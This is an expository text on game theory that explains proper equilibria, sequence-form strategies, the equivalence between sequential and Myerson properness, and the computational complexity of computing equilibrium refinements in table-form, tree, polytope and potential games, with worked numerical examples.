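We still need to know that some full-support mixture has this average and obeys the ratio rule. With two choices that have costs 1 and 2, and ε̂ = 0.01, x is (0.01, 0.0001). The obvious mixture with this average gives probability 0.01 to saying yes only to the first choice, 0.0001 to saying yes only to the second, and the rest to saying no to both. It doesn't have full support, because it gives zero probability to saying yes to both.

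The four plans, written as rows of zeros and ones, satisfy the equation

(1, 1) + (0, 0) = (1, 0) + (0, 1).

If we take a little probability from each plan on the right and give the same amount to each plan on the left, the average stays the same. Moving 0.000001 gives:

| Plan | Cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to both | 0 | 0.9899 | 0.989901 |
| Yes to the cheap choice only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.009999 |
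| Yes to the expensive choice only | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| Yes to both | 3 | 0 | 0.000001 |

In the last column, the probability of a yes is still 0.009999 + 0.000001 = 0.01 for the cheap choice and 0.0001 for the expensive one. Each plan is at most 0.0102 times as likely as the plan above it, so the mixture obeys the ratio rule at ε = 0.011, and (0.01, 0.0001) is an ε-proper best response for that ε.

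### Why the order of the combinations can stay unknown

With three choices, the ranking of the plans depends on how the costs add up. If the costs are 2, 3 and 4, saying yes to the two cheaper choices costs 5, which is worse than a yes to the third choice alone. If they are 1, 2 and 4, it costs 3, which is better. The sorted response is different in the two cases, but the method gives the same answer, (0.01, 0.0001, 0.000001), in both. That answer is correct because each case has its own mixture with this average:

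| Yes to | Cost (2, 3, 4) | Probability, about | Cost (1, 2, 4) | Probability, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 10⁻² | 1 | 10⁻² |
| 2 | 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 10⁻¹² | 6 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| all three | 9 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 | 10⁻¹² |

The average almost completely fixes the probabilities of the plans with a single yes but leaves those with several yeses flexible. To add a small probability δ to a plan with several yeses, we take δ from the single-yes plan for each choice it includes and give the remainder to the all-no plan. This works as long as the combined plan remains much rarer than the single-yes plan for whichever of its choices loses the most payoff. The ratio rule already requires this, because the combined plan loses at least as much.

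The combinations can therefore always be put in the right order, and the algorithm never needs to compute that order, so it avoids the counting problem. In the new answer, the exponent for a choice is only its rank among the d choices, whereas in the sorted response it is the number of plans better than the best plan that includes that choice.

This flexibility can loosen the ratio. With costs 2, 3 and 4, the mixture satisfies the ratio rule at about the same ε as before, 0.011. With costs 1, 2 and 4, the plan with yes on the first two has to fit between the plan with yes on only the second and the plan with yes on only the third. The probabilities of those two plans differ by a factor of only a hundred, so each of the two steps is a factor of about ten, and the mixture satisfies the rule only at about ε = 0.12.

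When there are more choices, more plans may have to fit in a single gap. With costs 1, 2, 4, …, 512, there are 255 plans between the single yes to 256 and the single yes to 512, so the gap has to hold 256 factors of ε. Zhang and colleagues find that ε̂ ≈ ε to the power 2ᵈ is always small enough. This is still doubly exponentially small, but the smallness is now confined to one number, ε̂, which the algorithm can treat as a symbol.

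The obvious mixture can fail when there are ties. If three choices are free, their costs don't limit how often the player says yes to them, so the player might say yes to each half the time. That mixture would then give probability ½ to each of the three single-yes plans and −½ to the plan that says no to everything. The general proof therefore starts from the mixture in which the player answers every question independently. In the example with two choices, this gives the last column of the table, since 0.99 · 0.9999 = 0.989901 and 0.01 · 0.0001 = 0.000001. With costs 2, 3 and 4, independent answers make the plan "1 and 2" very slightly more likely than "3" alone, although it is the worse plan. Shifting some probability corrects the order.

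### The sequence form

In most game trees, a player's choices are not independent, because one move can open or close off later ones. Hou, Cao and Dang (2026) give a small example in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*. Player 1 chooses Exit or Continue, and player 2 chooses left or right without seeing that choice. After Exit the game is over, and player 1 gets 0 against left and 6 against right. After Continue, player 1 sees player 2's move and chooses High or Low. Against left, High gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and Low gives 2. Against right, High gives 5 and Low gives 1.

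Player 1 has three information sets with two moves each, so there are eight complete plans. The four that start with Exit are copies of each other, which leaves five distinct plans.

The **sequence form** replaces plans with sequences, which are lists of the player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree. Player 1 has seven sequences: the empty one, Exit, Continue, and Continue followed by High or Low after left or after right. With perfect recall, exactly one sequence leads to each of the player's information sets, so the player has one more sequence than moves. Another yes/no decision adds two sequences but may double the number of plans.

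A strategy then consists of a weight x[σ] for each sequence σ, equal to the product of the probabilities of the moves in it. The weights have to satisfy a few linear conditions:

- The empty sequence has weight 1.
- At each information set, the weights of the sequences that end with a move there add up to the weight of the sequence leading to it.
- No weight is negative.

In the example, the weights of Exit and Continue add up to 1. The weights of High and Low after left add up to the weight of Continue, and so do the weights of High and Low after right.

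The sequence form makes payoffs linear in a player's strategy. With behavior strategies, the chance that player 1 continues and then chooses High is a product of two unknown probabilities, while in the sequence form it is a single unknown weight. Dividing a move's weight by the weight of the player's preceding move gives its probability in the behavior strategy. If Continue has weight 0.8 and High after left has weight 0.6, player 1 chooses High after left with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

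If we write each plan as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every sequence it plays, then the weights are the average of these rows under the mixed strategy, just as for the cards. von Stengel justifies using the weights with a theorem that two mixed strategies have the same weights exactly when they reach every point of the tree with the same probability, whatever the opponents do. He credits the idea to a 1962 paper by I. Romanovskii, which English-speaking researchers overlooked for decades. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo arrived at it independently in 1992, as did von Stengel in 1996.

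### What a sequence is worth

For the cards, the method ranked the choices by payoff. For a tree, it has to rank sequences, but it is less obvious what makes one sequence better than another, because a sequence is only part of a plan.

Suppose that player 2 chooses left and right equally often. The direct contribution of a sequence to player 1's payoff is the average payoff from the end points it leads to. Hou and colleagues contrast this with the best payoff that player 1 can get from any plan that plays the sequence. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity and write it u*(σ). The two measures are very different in the example:

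| Sequence | Direct contribution | u*(σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 4.5 |
| Exit | 3 | 3 |
| Continue | 0 | 4.5 |
| Continue, High after left | 2 | 4.5 |
| Continue, Low after left | 1 | 3.5 |
| Continue, High after right | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Continue, Low after right | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A player who continues and always chooses High gets 4.5, while exiting gives only 3, even though Exit has the highest direct contribution of any sequence. The u* column ranks Exit correctly and also lets us compare moves in different parts of the tree. Choosing Low after left lowers the best achievable payoff by 1, exiting lowers it by 1.5, and choosing Low after right lowers it by 2.

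Computing u*(σ) takes only one backward pass through the tree for each sequence σ. In that pass, we fix the moves in σ and take the best move everywhere else.

### Sequentially proper best responses

Zhang and colleagues apply Myerson's ratio rule to sequences ranked in this way. A strategy x is an **ε-sequentially proper best response** if every sequence has positive weight and, for any two sequences σ and σ′,

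if u*(σ) < u*(σ′), then x[σ] ≤ ε · x[σ′].

The rule applies to every pair of sequences, however far apart they are in the tree. In the example, weights of 0.01 for Low after left, 0.0001 for Exit and 0.000001 for Low after right satisfy it at ε = 0.011. The sequence-form conditions then fix the other weights at 0.9999 for Continue, 0.9899 for High after left and 0.999899 for High after right.

The new part is comparing moves at different information sets. In *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, Hansen and Lund had already combined the sequence form with permutahedra, but they gave each information set its own permutahedron. This ranks moves only within each set, which is enough for quasi-proper equilibrium. In this game, it gives Exit a weight of ε and each of the two Low moves a weight of ε³. The two Low moves are then equally likely, although one is a worse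 mistake than the other, and Exit is far more likely than Low after left, although Exit is the worse mistake.

For fixed ε and fixed opponents, the values u*(σ) are fixed numbers, so finding such a response means solving a system of linear conditions. With d now standing for the number of sequences, the system asks for a list of weights x such that:

- x satisfies the conditions of the sequence form.
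- x[σ] ≥ (ε/2)ᵈ for every sequence σ.
- x[σ] ≤ ε · x[σ′] for every pair with u*(σ) < u*(σ′).

The example has fifteen conditions of the last kind. With 52 cards, there are 105 sequences and at most 5,460 such conditions, compared with about 10³¹ pairs of plans. Solving linear systems with thousands of conditions is routine.

The lower bound keeps every weight away from zero, as the floor did in Myerson's existence proof. The paper shows by direct construction that the system still has a solution for every ε up to ⅔. The construction sorts the sequences by u*, placing earlier sequences first when there are ties. At each information set, it gives every move except one best move the weight ε̂ᵏ, where ε̂ = ε/2 and k is the sequence's position in the order. The best move gets the rest of the weight that leads to the set. This remainder is always a power of ε̂ minus smaller powers. Since ε̂ is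 at most ⅓, the smaller powers add up to at most half of the larger one, so there is always enough left.

### The equivalence theorem

A sequentially proper best response obeys a ratio rule for sequences, while Myerson's rule is about complete plans. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two rules lead to the same place. Let N be the number of plans, with copies merged, and let

ε̂ = εᴺ⁺¹ / (8N²d).

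Then every ε̂-proper best response is an ε-sequentially proper best response, and every ε̂-sequentially proper best response is an ε-proper best response. So as each player's ε goes to zero, the two kinds of profile have the same limits, which are exactly the proper equilibria of the table.

The step from plans to sequences uses the same counting argument as the proof that a proper equilibrium induces a quasi-perfect one. If u*(σ) < u*(σ′), every plan that plays σ is worse than the best plan that plays σ′, so x[σ] is at most N · ε̂ times x[σ′].

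To go from sequences to plans, we need a mixture of plans that has the given weights and satisfies Myerson's rule. The proof constructs this mixture by shifting probability, as with the cards.

1. Start with the mixture in which the player chooses independently at each information set, with the probabilities that the weights imply. It has full support and the right average.
2. For each sequence, mark the likeliest plan that plays it. At most N plans share the weight of a sequence σ, so the marked plan has at least x[σ]/N. A plan that plays σ and makes an inferior move somewhere else has far less than that. The marked plan must therefore be a best plan among those that play σ, with a payoff of u*(σ). The marked plans are then already in the right order, because the weights of their sequences are.
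3. Every other plan is a combination of the marked plans for the sequences it plays, with coefficients that add up to 1. Shifting probability according to this combination changes the plan's probability without changing the average.
4. No plan earns more than the marked plans for its own sequences, since each of those is the best for its sequence. If a plan is nearly as likely as the rarest of these, the two must tie, and it can stay as it is. All the others can have any positive probability up to a small fraction of that plan's, so each can go into its proper place in the ranking.

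In the example, suppose player 2 now chooses left nine times in ten. Exit becomes player 1's worst mistake, Low after left is the second worst, and Low after right is the mildest. Their weights are 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01, respectively.

| Plan | Payoff | Independent choices | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, always High | 4.1 | 0.989900 | 0.989909 |
| Continue, Low only after right | 3.7 | 0.009999 | 0.009990 |
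| Continue, Low only after left | 2.3 | 0.000099 | 0.000090 |
| Continue, always Low | 1.9 | 0.000001 | 0.000010 |
| Exit | 0.6 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

With independent choices, "always Low" is about as likely as Exit, although its payoff is more than three times as high. It is the only unmarked plan, and it equals the sum of the two plans with a single Low minus "always High". Moving 0.000009 from the plans with a single Low to "always Low" and "always High" therefore leaves every weight unchanged. After this change, "always Low" is about one-ninth as likely as the plan above it and ten times as likely as Exit, and the whole mixture obeys Myerson's rule at ε = 0.12.

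In general, up to N plans may have to fit between two neighboring marked plans, each less likely than the last by a factor of ε, so the formula for ε̂ contains εᴺ⁺¹. The factor 8N²d allows for small inaccuracies in the other steps. The paper's final formula for the probability of an inserted plan contains ε⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of better plans. The exponent should be +n, because −n would make worse plans more likely.

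### How much smaller ε̂ has to be

N can be exponential in the size of the tree, so ε̂ can be doubly exponentially small. Ten yes/no choices give 1,024 plans and 21 sequences. If ε is ½, the theorem requires an ε̂ of about 2⁻¹⁰⁵².

A better proof might allow a larger ε̂, but ε̂ would still have to be extremely small. With costs 1, 2, 4, …, 512, every ½-proper best response puts probability at most 2⁻⁵⁰³ on saying yes to the most expensive choice. But for any ε̂ up to ⅔, there is an ε̂-sequentially proper best response in which all 21 weights are at least (ε̂/2)²¹. At ε̂ = ½, this bound is 2⁻⁴², far above 2⁻⁵⁰³. For the sequence rule to guarantee ½-properness, (ε̂/2)²¹ must be no more than 2⁻⁵⁰³, so ε̂ must be below about one in eight million. With thirty choices, the same calculation limits ε̂ to a number with 8.8 million zeros after the binary point.

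At a fixed ε, the rule for sequences is much weaker than the rule for plans. The two agree only in the limit, but this is enough for computing proper equilibria, which are defined as limits.

Hou and colleagues independently proved the same equivalence at about the same time, under the name "sequence-form proper equilibrium". They also compare sequences by the best payoff of a plan that plays them, but they construct the mixture differently. Once the weights are fixed, some of the plans' probabilities are still free. In the example with five plans, only the probability of "always Low" is free. Hou and colleagues set the free probabilities in order of payoff, each at least a fixed small fraction of the next better one, and then use the weights to solve for the others.

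If ε is small enough, their argument turns a ratio of ε between sequences into a ratio of ε to the power 1/(2w) between plans, where w is one more than the largest number of free probabilities any player has. In the example, w is 2, so the ratio is the fourth root of ε. With ten yes/no choices, there are 1,013 free probabilities, so w is 1,014 and the ratio is the 2,028th root of ε.

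## Is a proper equilibrium harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium?

Finding a proper equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, because every proper equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. For games in table form, the two tasks have the same computational complexity, even though Myerson's rule ranks even the strategies that nobody intends to use. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved the same for game trees. They also found a class of games in which a proper equilibrium is almost certainly harder to find.

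### Problems that always have a solution

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Nobody knows of such an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players.

The standard evidence that a problem is hard is a proof that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would answer all of these questions quickly. But computing a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. If we could turn any question in NP into a game, and any equilibrium of that game back into the right answer, then every no answer would also have a short, checkable proof, namely the equilibrium, because every game has one. Most researchers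 doubt that every no answer has such a proof.

Complexity theorists therefore group such problems by the reason a solution exists. One problem reduces to another if a fast program can translate its inputs into inputs of the other and translate the other's solutions back. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, so all complete problems of a class are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

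The complexity class **PPAD**, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, is based on the fact that a path with a beginning also has an end. Its defining problem uses a network of arrows in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given one point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. The network may have 2¹⁰⁰ points, with two short programs that compute the next and previous points. Following the path always works, but it can take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

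PPAD can also be described equivalently in terms of fixed points, which is closer to game theory. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) credits this description to Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis. The input is a circuit, a list of arithmetic steps that computes a continuous function from lists of numbers between 0 and 1 to lists of the same kind. The task is to find a fixed point of the function, which exists by Brouwer's theorem. If the circuit uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication by constants, maximum and minimum, the function is piecewise linear and has a fixed point in rational numbers. The problems that reduce to finding such a point are exactly those in PPAD.

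The 2×2 game in which both players get 1 at (Up, Left) and 0 everywhere else gives a small example. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up pays q more than Down, and Left pays p more than Right. Consider the function that replaces

p by min(1, p + q) and q by min(1, q + p).

The first number stays the same only if q = 0 or p = 1, and the second only if p = 0 or q = 1. So the fixed points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the game's two Nash equilibria.

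If we now keep both probabilities between ε/(1 + ε) and 1/(1 + ε), as the permutahedron does for two strategies, and replace the 1 in each minimum by 1/(1 + ε), then p and q are positive, so each must be at its upper limit. The only fixed point is p = q = 1/(1 + ε), which converges to (Up, Left) as ε goes to 0, so the implausible equilibrium is ruled out. The circuit is no more complicated than before.

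With three players, a player's expected payoff contains products of the other two players' probabilities, so the circuit has to multiply variables, and its fixed points may be irrational. For example, the positive solution of x = 1 − x² is (√5 − 1)/2, which no computer can write out in full as a decimal. FIXP is the class of exact fixed-point problems for circuits that can also multiply and divide. In FIXPₐ, the task is to find a rational point within a given distance δ of an exact fixed point. Yannakakis (2008) gives two-player Nash equilibrium as the typical complete problem for PPAD, and Nash equilibrium with three or more players as the typical one for FIXP.

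Being near an equilibrium is a stricter requirement than almost satisfying the equilibrium conditions. If a player's two strategies always give payoffs of 1 and 0.999, choosing the second lowers the payoff by only 0.001, but it is as far as possible from the only equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis study the stricter requirement for games with three or more players in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*. Zhang and colleagues explain that only this requirement makes sense for refinements. A proper equilibrium is the limit of a sequence, and loosening the best-response condition at a single profile does not show whether a suitable sequence exists.

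### Games in table form

Every proper equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so finding one, like finding a Nash equilibrium, is PPAD-hard with two players and FIXPₐ-hard with three or more. A separate proof was needed to show that requiring properness doesn't make the problem harder.

Troels Bjerre Sørensen proved this for two players in 2012. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) listed the case of more players as an open problem. In 2018, Hansen and Lund showed that finding a point near a proper equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete with three or more players. They also extended Sørensen's result to polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each opponent and adds up the payoffs.

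The proof of membership in FIXPₐ is the existence proof that uses Brouwer's theorem instead of Kakutani's. A circuit can carry out the proof's rounds of cuts with arithmetic, maxima and minima. To ensure that the result is near a proper equilibrium, ε may have to be doubly exponentially small, but a circuit can produce such numbers with few multiplications. Squaring ½ forty times, for example, takes only forty gates and gives ½ to the power 2⁴⁰, which has over a trillion binary digits. Nobody has to write this number out, because the final answer only needs to be a rational point within δ of the equilibrium.

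### Gates that work only at a fixed point

Earlier proofs of PPAD membership for two-player and polymatrix games each needed a new construction and a new argument that a path-following algorithm would not get stuck. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) replaced these constructions with one reusable component.

Circuits compute continuous functions, but a best response can jump. In the 2×2 game, any strategy is a best response for the row player when q = 0, but only Up is when q is positive. The circuit above doesn't compute this response. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, it gives 0.3, although the best response is 1. However, the circuit only needs to be correct at a fixed point, where its output equals p, and its output equals p only if p is a best response.

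The component of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues works in the same way but can solve any bounded linear optimisation problem. It can also solve systems of conditional constraints, in which an inequality applies only when some other quantity is positive. Myerson's rule already has this form:

pₛ ≤ ε · pₜ applies whenever vₜ − vₛ > 0.

With 100 strategies, a player has 9,900 such conditions. If two strategies tie, neither condition between them applies, as the definition requires. Combining one gate per player with Myerson's lower bound on the probabilities gives a circuit whose fixed points are ε-proper equilibria. The 2024 article uses this construction for two-player games, polymatrix games, and games whose payoff tables are too large to write out but whose payoffs can be computed by a short piecewise-linear circuit. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* uses a similar gate to place ε-proper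 equilibrium in FIXP for any number of players.

### Checking can be harder than finding

To check a Nash equilibrium, we compute the payoff of each pure strategy against the other players' strategies and see whether any player could gain by switching. In two-player games, linear programming can also check whether an equilibrium is perfect, because it can detect weakly dominated strategies. Hansen and Lund proved that checking whether an equilibrium is proper is NP-complete, even with two players and a profile of pure strategies.

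Hansen and Lund's proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its literals is true. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses is NP-complete. In their game, each player has one strategy for each literal, variable and clause, and two more called f and g. If either player chooses g, both get 1. If both choose f, they get 2 each.

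Every strategy has payoff 1 against g, so at (g, g) only mistakes can make one strategy better than another. The ratio rule forces those mistakes to look like an equilibrium of the game without g. One such equilibrium is (f, f). In any other, both players use the n true literals of a satisfying assignment, all equally likely.

The clause strategies rule out assignments that leave a clause unsatisfied. A clause gives a payoff of 2 against a literal it doesn't contain and 2 − n against one it does, so a clause with k true literals gives 2 − k on average against the players' literals. If k is zero, the clause gives 2, while the true literals give only 1 against each other. Clauses and literals give the same low payoffs against everything else, so a player would do better by switching to the clause, and the original strategies are not an equilibrium. The variable strategies similarly ensure that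 the players' literals cover every variable.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, the mistakes must concentrate on f. Choosing f then gives a payoff of almost 2 against them, so a player who expects them should not play g, and (g, g) is not proper. If some assignment satisfies the formula, mistakes that follow it make (g, g) proper. Finding a proper equilibrium of this game is still trivial, because (f, f) is a strict equilibrium.

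With three or more players, checking whether a strategy profile is a proper equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

This complicates the definition of PPAD, since many authors require that a fast program can check solutions. Zhang and colleagues drop this requirement, and *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* defends the choice with an extreme example. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program halts.

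Hansen and Lund keep solutions checkable by asking for a *symbolic* proper equilibrium, whose probabilities are polynomials in ε divided by their sum. In Myerson's 3×3 game, one solution gives each player's strategies the weights 1, ε and ε². Against these weights, the row player gets 1 − 9ε² from T, −7ε² from M and −9 − 7ε − 7ε² from B, before dividing by the sum of the weights. Comparing coefficients from the lowest power upwards shows that T is better than M and M is better than B for all small ε, so the weights are in the right order. The limiting probabilities alone do not provide this evidence.

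Other refinements differ in computational difficulty. In *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, Hansen and Nie (2026) study quasi-strict equilibria, in which players use all their best responses with positive probability. Every two-player game has such an equilibrium, but some three-player games don't, and deciding whether one exists is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities.

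Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, consider the index of an equilibrium, a label of +1 or −1 that tells at which end of a path in the PPAD network it lies. The labels of all equilibria add up to +1. Asking for an equilibrium with index +1 is like asking for the end of a path and refusing another beginning. This defines PPADS, a class that contains PPAD and may be larger. For two-player games in table form:

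| | Finding one | Checking a given profile |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
| Perfect | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
| Quasi-strict | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
| Proper | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |
| Nash with index +1 (isolated equilibria) | PPADS-complete | Polynomial time |

### Game trees

These results don't settle the question for game trees, because a tree's payoff table may be exponentially larger than the tree. Miltersen and Sørensen's *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (2007) gives a polynomial-time method for two-player zero-sum trees, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For other trees, the closest result is Hansen and Lund's 2021 proof that computing a quasi-proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXPₐ-complete with more.

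Zhang and colleagues prove that a proper equilibrium of the table belongs to the same classes when the input is the tree. Their circuit takes a sequence-form strategy for each player and performs three steps for every player:

1. It computes the payoff contribution of each of the player's sequences, given the other players' weights.
2. It computes u*(σ), the best payoff from any plan that plays the sequence σ, in a backward pass through the tree that uses only sums and maxima.
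3. It passes these values to a conditional gate, which solves the linear system for a sequentially proper best response. The gate applies the ratio condition for σ and σ′ only when u*(σ′) − u*(σ) > 0.

The output is a new strategy for each player. If the output equals the input, every player is playing a sequentially proper best response to the others. With two players, step 1 only multiplies the opponent's weights by fixed payoffs, so the circuit is piecewise linear and the problem is in PPAD. With three or more, step 1 multiplies the other players' weights together, which puts the problem in FIXPₐ.

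### Why ε need not be astronomically small

The circuit computes an equilibrium for one value of ε, but a proper equilibrium is a limit as ε goes to 0. We therefore need an ε small enough to determine the limit but large enough to write down.

With two players, the circuit's fixed points are the solutions of a system of linear equations and inequalities in which certain inequalities must hold with equality. For each choice of those inequalities, each coordinate of the solution is a ratio of polynomials in ε. The signs of such polynomials determine whether the solution satisfies the remaining inequalities. When ε is small and positive, a polynomial has the same sign as its lowest-power term with a nonzero coefficient. If the coefficients are integers of absolute value at most C, this is true for every positive ε below 1/(C + 1).

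The modified version of Myerson's game, with payoffs of −1,007 in place of two of the −9s, shows how larger payoffs require a smaller ε. If the column player chooses C, L and R with weights 1, ε and ε², T's payoff exceeds M's by ε − 1,000ε². This difference is negative at ε = 0.01 and positive below 0.001, and the general bound gives 1/1,001. A coefficient with four digits therefore requires an ε with about three decimal places. The coefficients that come from a tree may be exponentially large, but they have only polynomially many digits, so the required ε also has polynomially many digits and is singly exponentially small.

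Gabriele Farina and Nicola Gatti proved a general theorem of this kind in 2017, and Zhang and colleagues apply it. Once ε is below the threshold, the same choice of which inequalities hold with equality remains valid down to zero. The algorithm can therefore solve the equations at that ε, then solve them again with the same choice and ε set to zero, which gives the proper equilibrium exactly.

The profile the algorithm finds along the way may be far from ε-proper in Myerson's sense. With the ten yes/no choices in which saying yes lowers the payoff by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the weights 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and so on down to 10⁻³⁰ satisfy the rule for sequences at ε = 0.0011, but even a ½-proper best response would need a last weight below 10⁻¹⁵¹. If the weights are instead written as ε̂, ε̂² and so on, setting ε̂ to zero gives a no to every choice, which is the correct limit under both rules.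 The equivalence theorem guarantees that the limits always agree, so the algorithm never has to write down an ε-proper profile.

This shortcut isn't available with three or more players, because the equations are no longer linear. For that case, Zhang and colleagues prove a doubly exponentially small bound, which the circuit computes by repeated squaring.

### Where a proper equilibrium is harder to find

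A polytope is a bounded region described by linear inequalities, such as a cube or a pyramid. In a polytope game, each player's pure strategies are the corners of a polytope, and the payoffs are linear in each player's point in their polytope. The sequence form turns every game tree into a polytope game, with the plans as corners. Choosing a route through a network is another example. A short list of inequalities can describe a polytope with exponentially many corners.

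For two players with payoffs linear in each player's point, finding a Nash equilibrium of a polytope game is still in PPAD. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard, even if the two players always receive the same payoff. Their proof uses the Partition problem, the problem of deciding whether we can put a plus or minus sign in front of each whole-number weight in a list so that the total is zero. This is possible for the weights (1, 1), since 1 − 1 = 0, but not for (1, 2).

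In the corresponding game, player 1 either exits or chooses a number zᵢ between −1 and 1 for each weight wᵢ, such that the total S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … is at most 1. Player 2 chooses 0 or 1. If player 2 chooses 0, both players get S, or −½ after an exit. If player 2 chooses 1, both payoffs rise by c(1 − S), or fall by c after an exit, where c = 1/(3(1 + W)) and W is the sum of the weights.

Player 1 does best by reaching S = 1. Player 2's choice then makes no difference, so player 2 can choose either 0 or 1 in a Nash equilibrium. The same is true in a perfect equilibrium, because neither choice is weakly dominated. Choosing 1 is better if player 1 puts a minus sign on everything, and choosing 0 is better if player 1 exits. Player 2's decision therefore depends on which of player 1's mistakes is more likely.

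For the weights (1, 1), c is 1/9. The last column gives one set of trembles that obeys the ratio rule with ε at 0.01, before division by their sum:

| Player 1's corner | S | Payoff if player 2 chooses 0 | Payoff if player 2 chooses 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 each |
| Exit | – | −0.5 | −0.61 | 0.0001 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | −1.67 | 0.000001 |

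The corners in the second row are the two ways of splitting the weights evenly. Both are better for player 1 than exiting, so player 1 is far more likely to choose them by mistake. By choosing 1, player 2 gains 1/9 against either split and loses 1/9 against an exit. Since an exit is only a hundredth as likely as each split, player 2 chooses 1.

For the weights (1, 2), c is 1/12:

| Player 1's corner | S | Payoff if player 2 chooses 0 | Payoff if player 2 chooses 1 | Weight |
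|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| Exit | – | −0.5 | −0.58 | 0.01 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.83 | 0.0001 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 | −2.67 | 0.000001 |

No corner has S = 0, so exiting is now the most likely mistake. When it happens, player 2 loses 1/12 by having chosen 1 instead of 0. Choosing 1 gains 2/12 and 4/12 after the two mistakes that favor it, but these are too rare to make up for the loss, so player 2 chooses 0.

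The same happens with any list of weights. Player 1 ranks a corner between the best corners and the exit exactly when it is an even split. In every proper equilibrium, player 2 chooses 1 if an even split exists and 0 if none does. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding a proper equilibrium of every polytope game would therefore solve Partition, and with it every problem in NP, in polynomial time. The proof depends on weights with many digits, as the counting result for the sorted response did, because a standard method solves Partition quickly when the weights are small.

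Trees avoid this difficulty because every plan gives each sequence a weight of 0 or 1. The plans that play a given sequence are therefore the corners of a single face, and linear programming can find the best of them. In the Partition game, the corners with S below 1 don't form a face. Linear programming can find the best corner overall, but it can't find the best corner with S below 1, which the ranking of mistakes depends on.

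Zhang and colleagues know of no earlier class of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Checking whether a given profile is a proper equilibrium is also NP-hard in these games. However, player 2's move reveals whether an even split exists but not which signs produce it, so the proof doesn't show that finding a proper equilibrium is as hard as finding a solution to every NP problem.

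### Potential games

In a potential game, whenever one player switches strategies, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The simplest examples are games in which all players get the same payoff. Traffic games, in which a road's delay depends on the number of drivers who choose it, are another example. If players take turns switching to better strategies, the potential rises every time, so the process must stop at a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, though possibly after exponentially many steps. The corresponding complexity class is PLS (polynomial local search), which contains the problems whose solution is a point that no small step improves.

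*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* proves that finding a pure proper equilibrium is PLS-complete, as is finding a pure Nash equilibrium, when each player's strategies are listed explicitly and a short formula gives the potential. In the proof, each player chooses an ordering of their strategies instead of a single strategy, and gives the strategies weights 1, ε, ε² and so on in that order. A player improves by sorting the strategies by payoff, with the payoffs calculated as polynomials in ε.

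In Myerson's 3×3 game, where both players always get the same payoff, ordinary improvement stops at (M, C). Suppose the players instead start with the orders M, T, B and C, L, R. The leading term of the potential, before division by the sums of the weights, is −13ε². T gives the row player ε − 9ε² and M gives −7ε², so the row player moves T to the front, which raises the leading term to ε. The column player then moves L to the front, which raises it to 1. No further step increases the potential, so the process ends at the proper equilibrium (T, L). The same argument shows that every potential game has a proper equilibrium in pure strategies.

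Improvement with trembles and ordinary improvement can take very different amounts of time. In one family of games, groups of three players vote on which side of a divided network each node should be on. Once the three agree, none of them can change the result alone, so ordinary improvement soon stops. With trembles, any vote may be decisive, so the players keep improving the division, which can take exponentially many steps. In another family, trembles lead two players straight to a large common reward, while ordinary improvement can take exponentially long to settle on a worse outcome.

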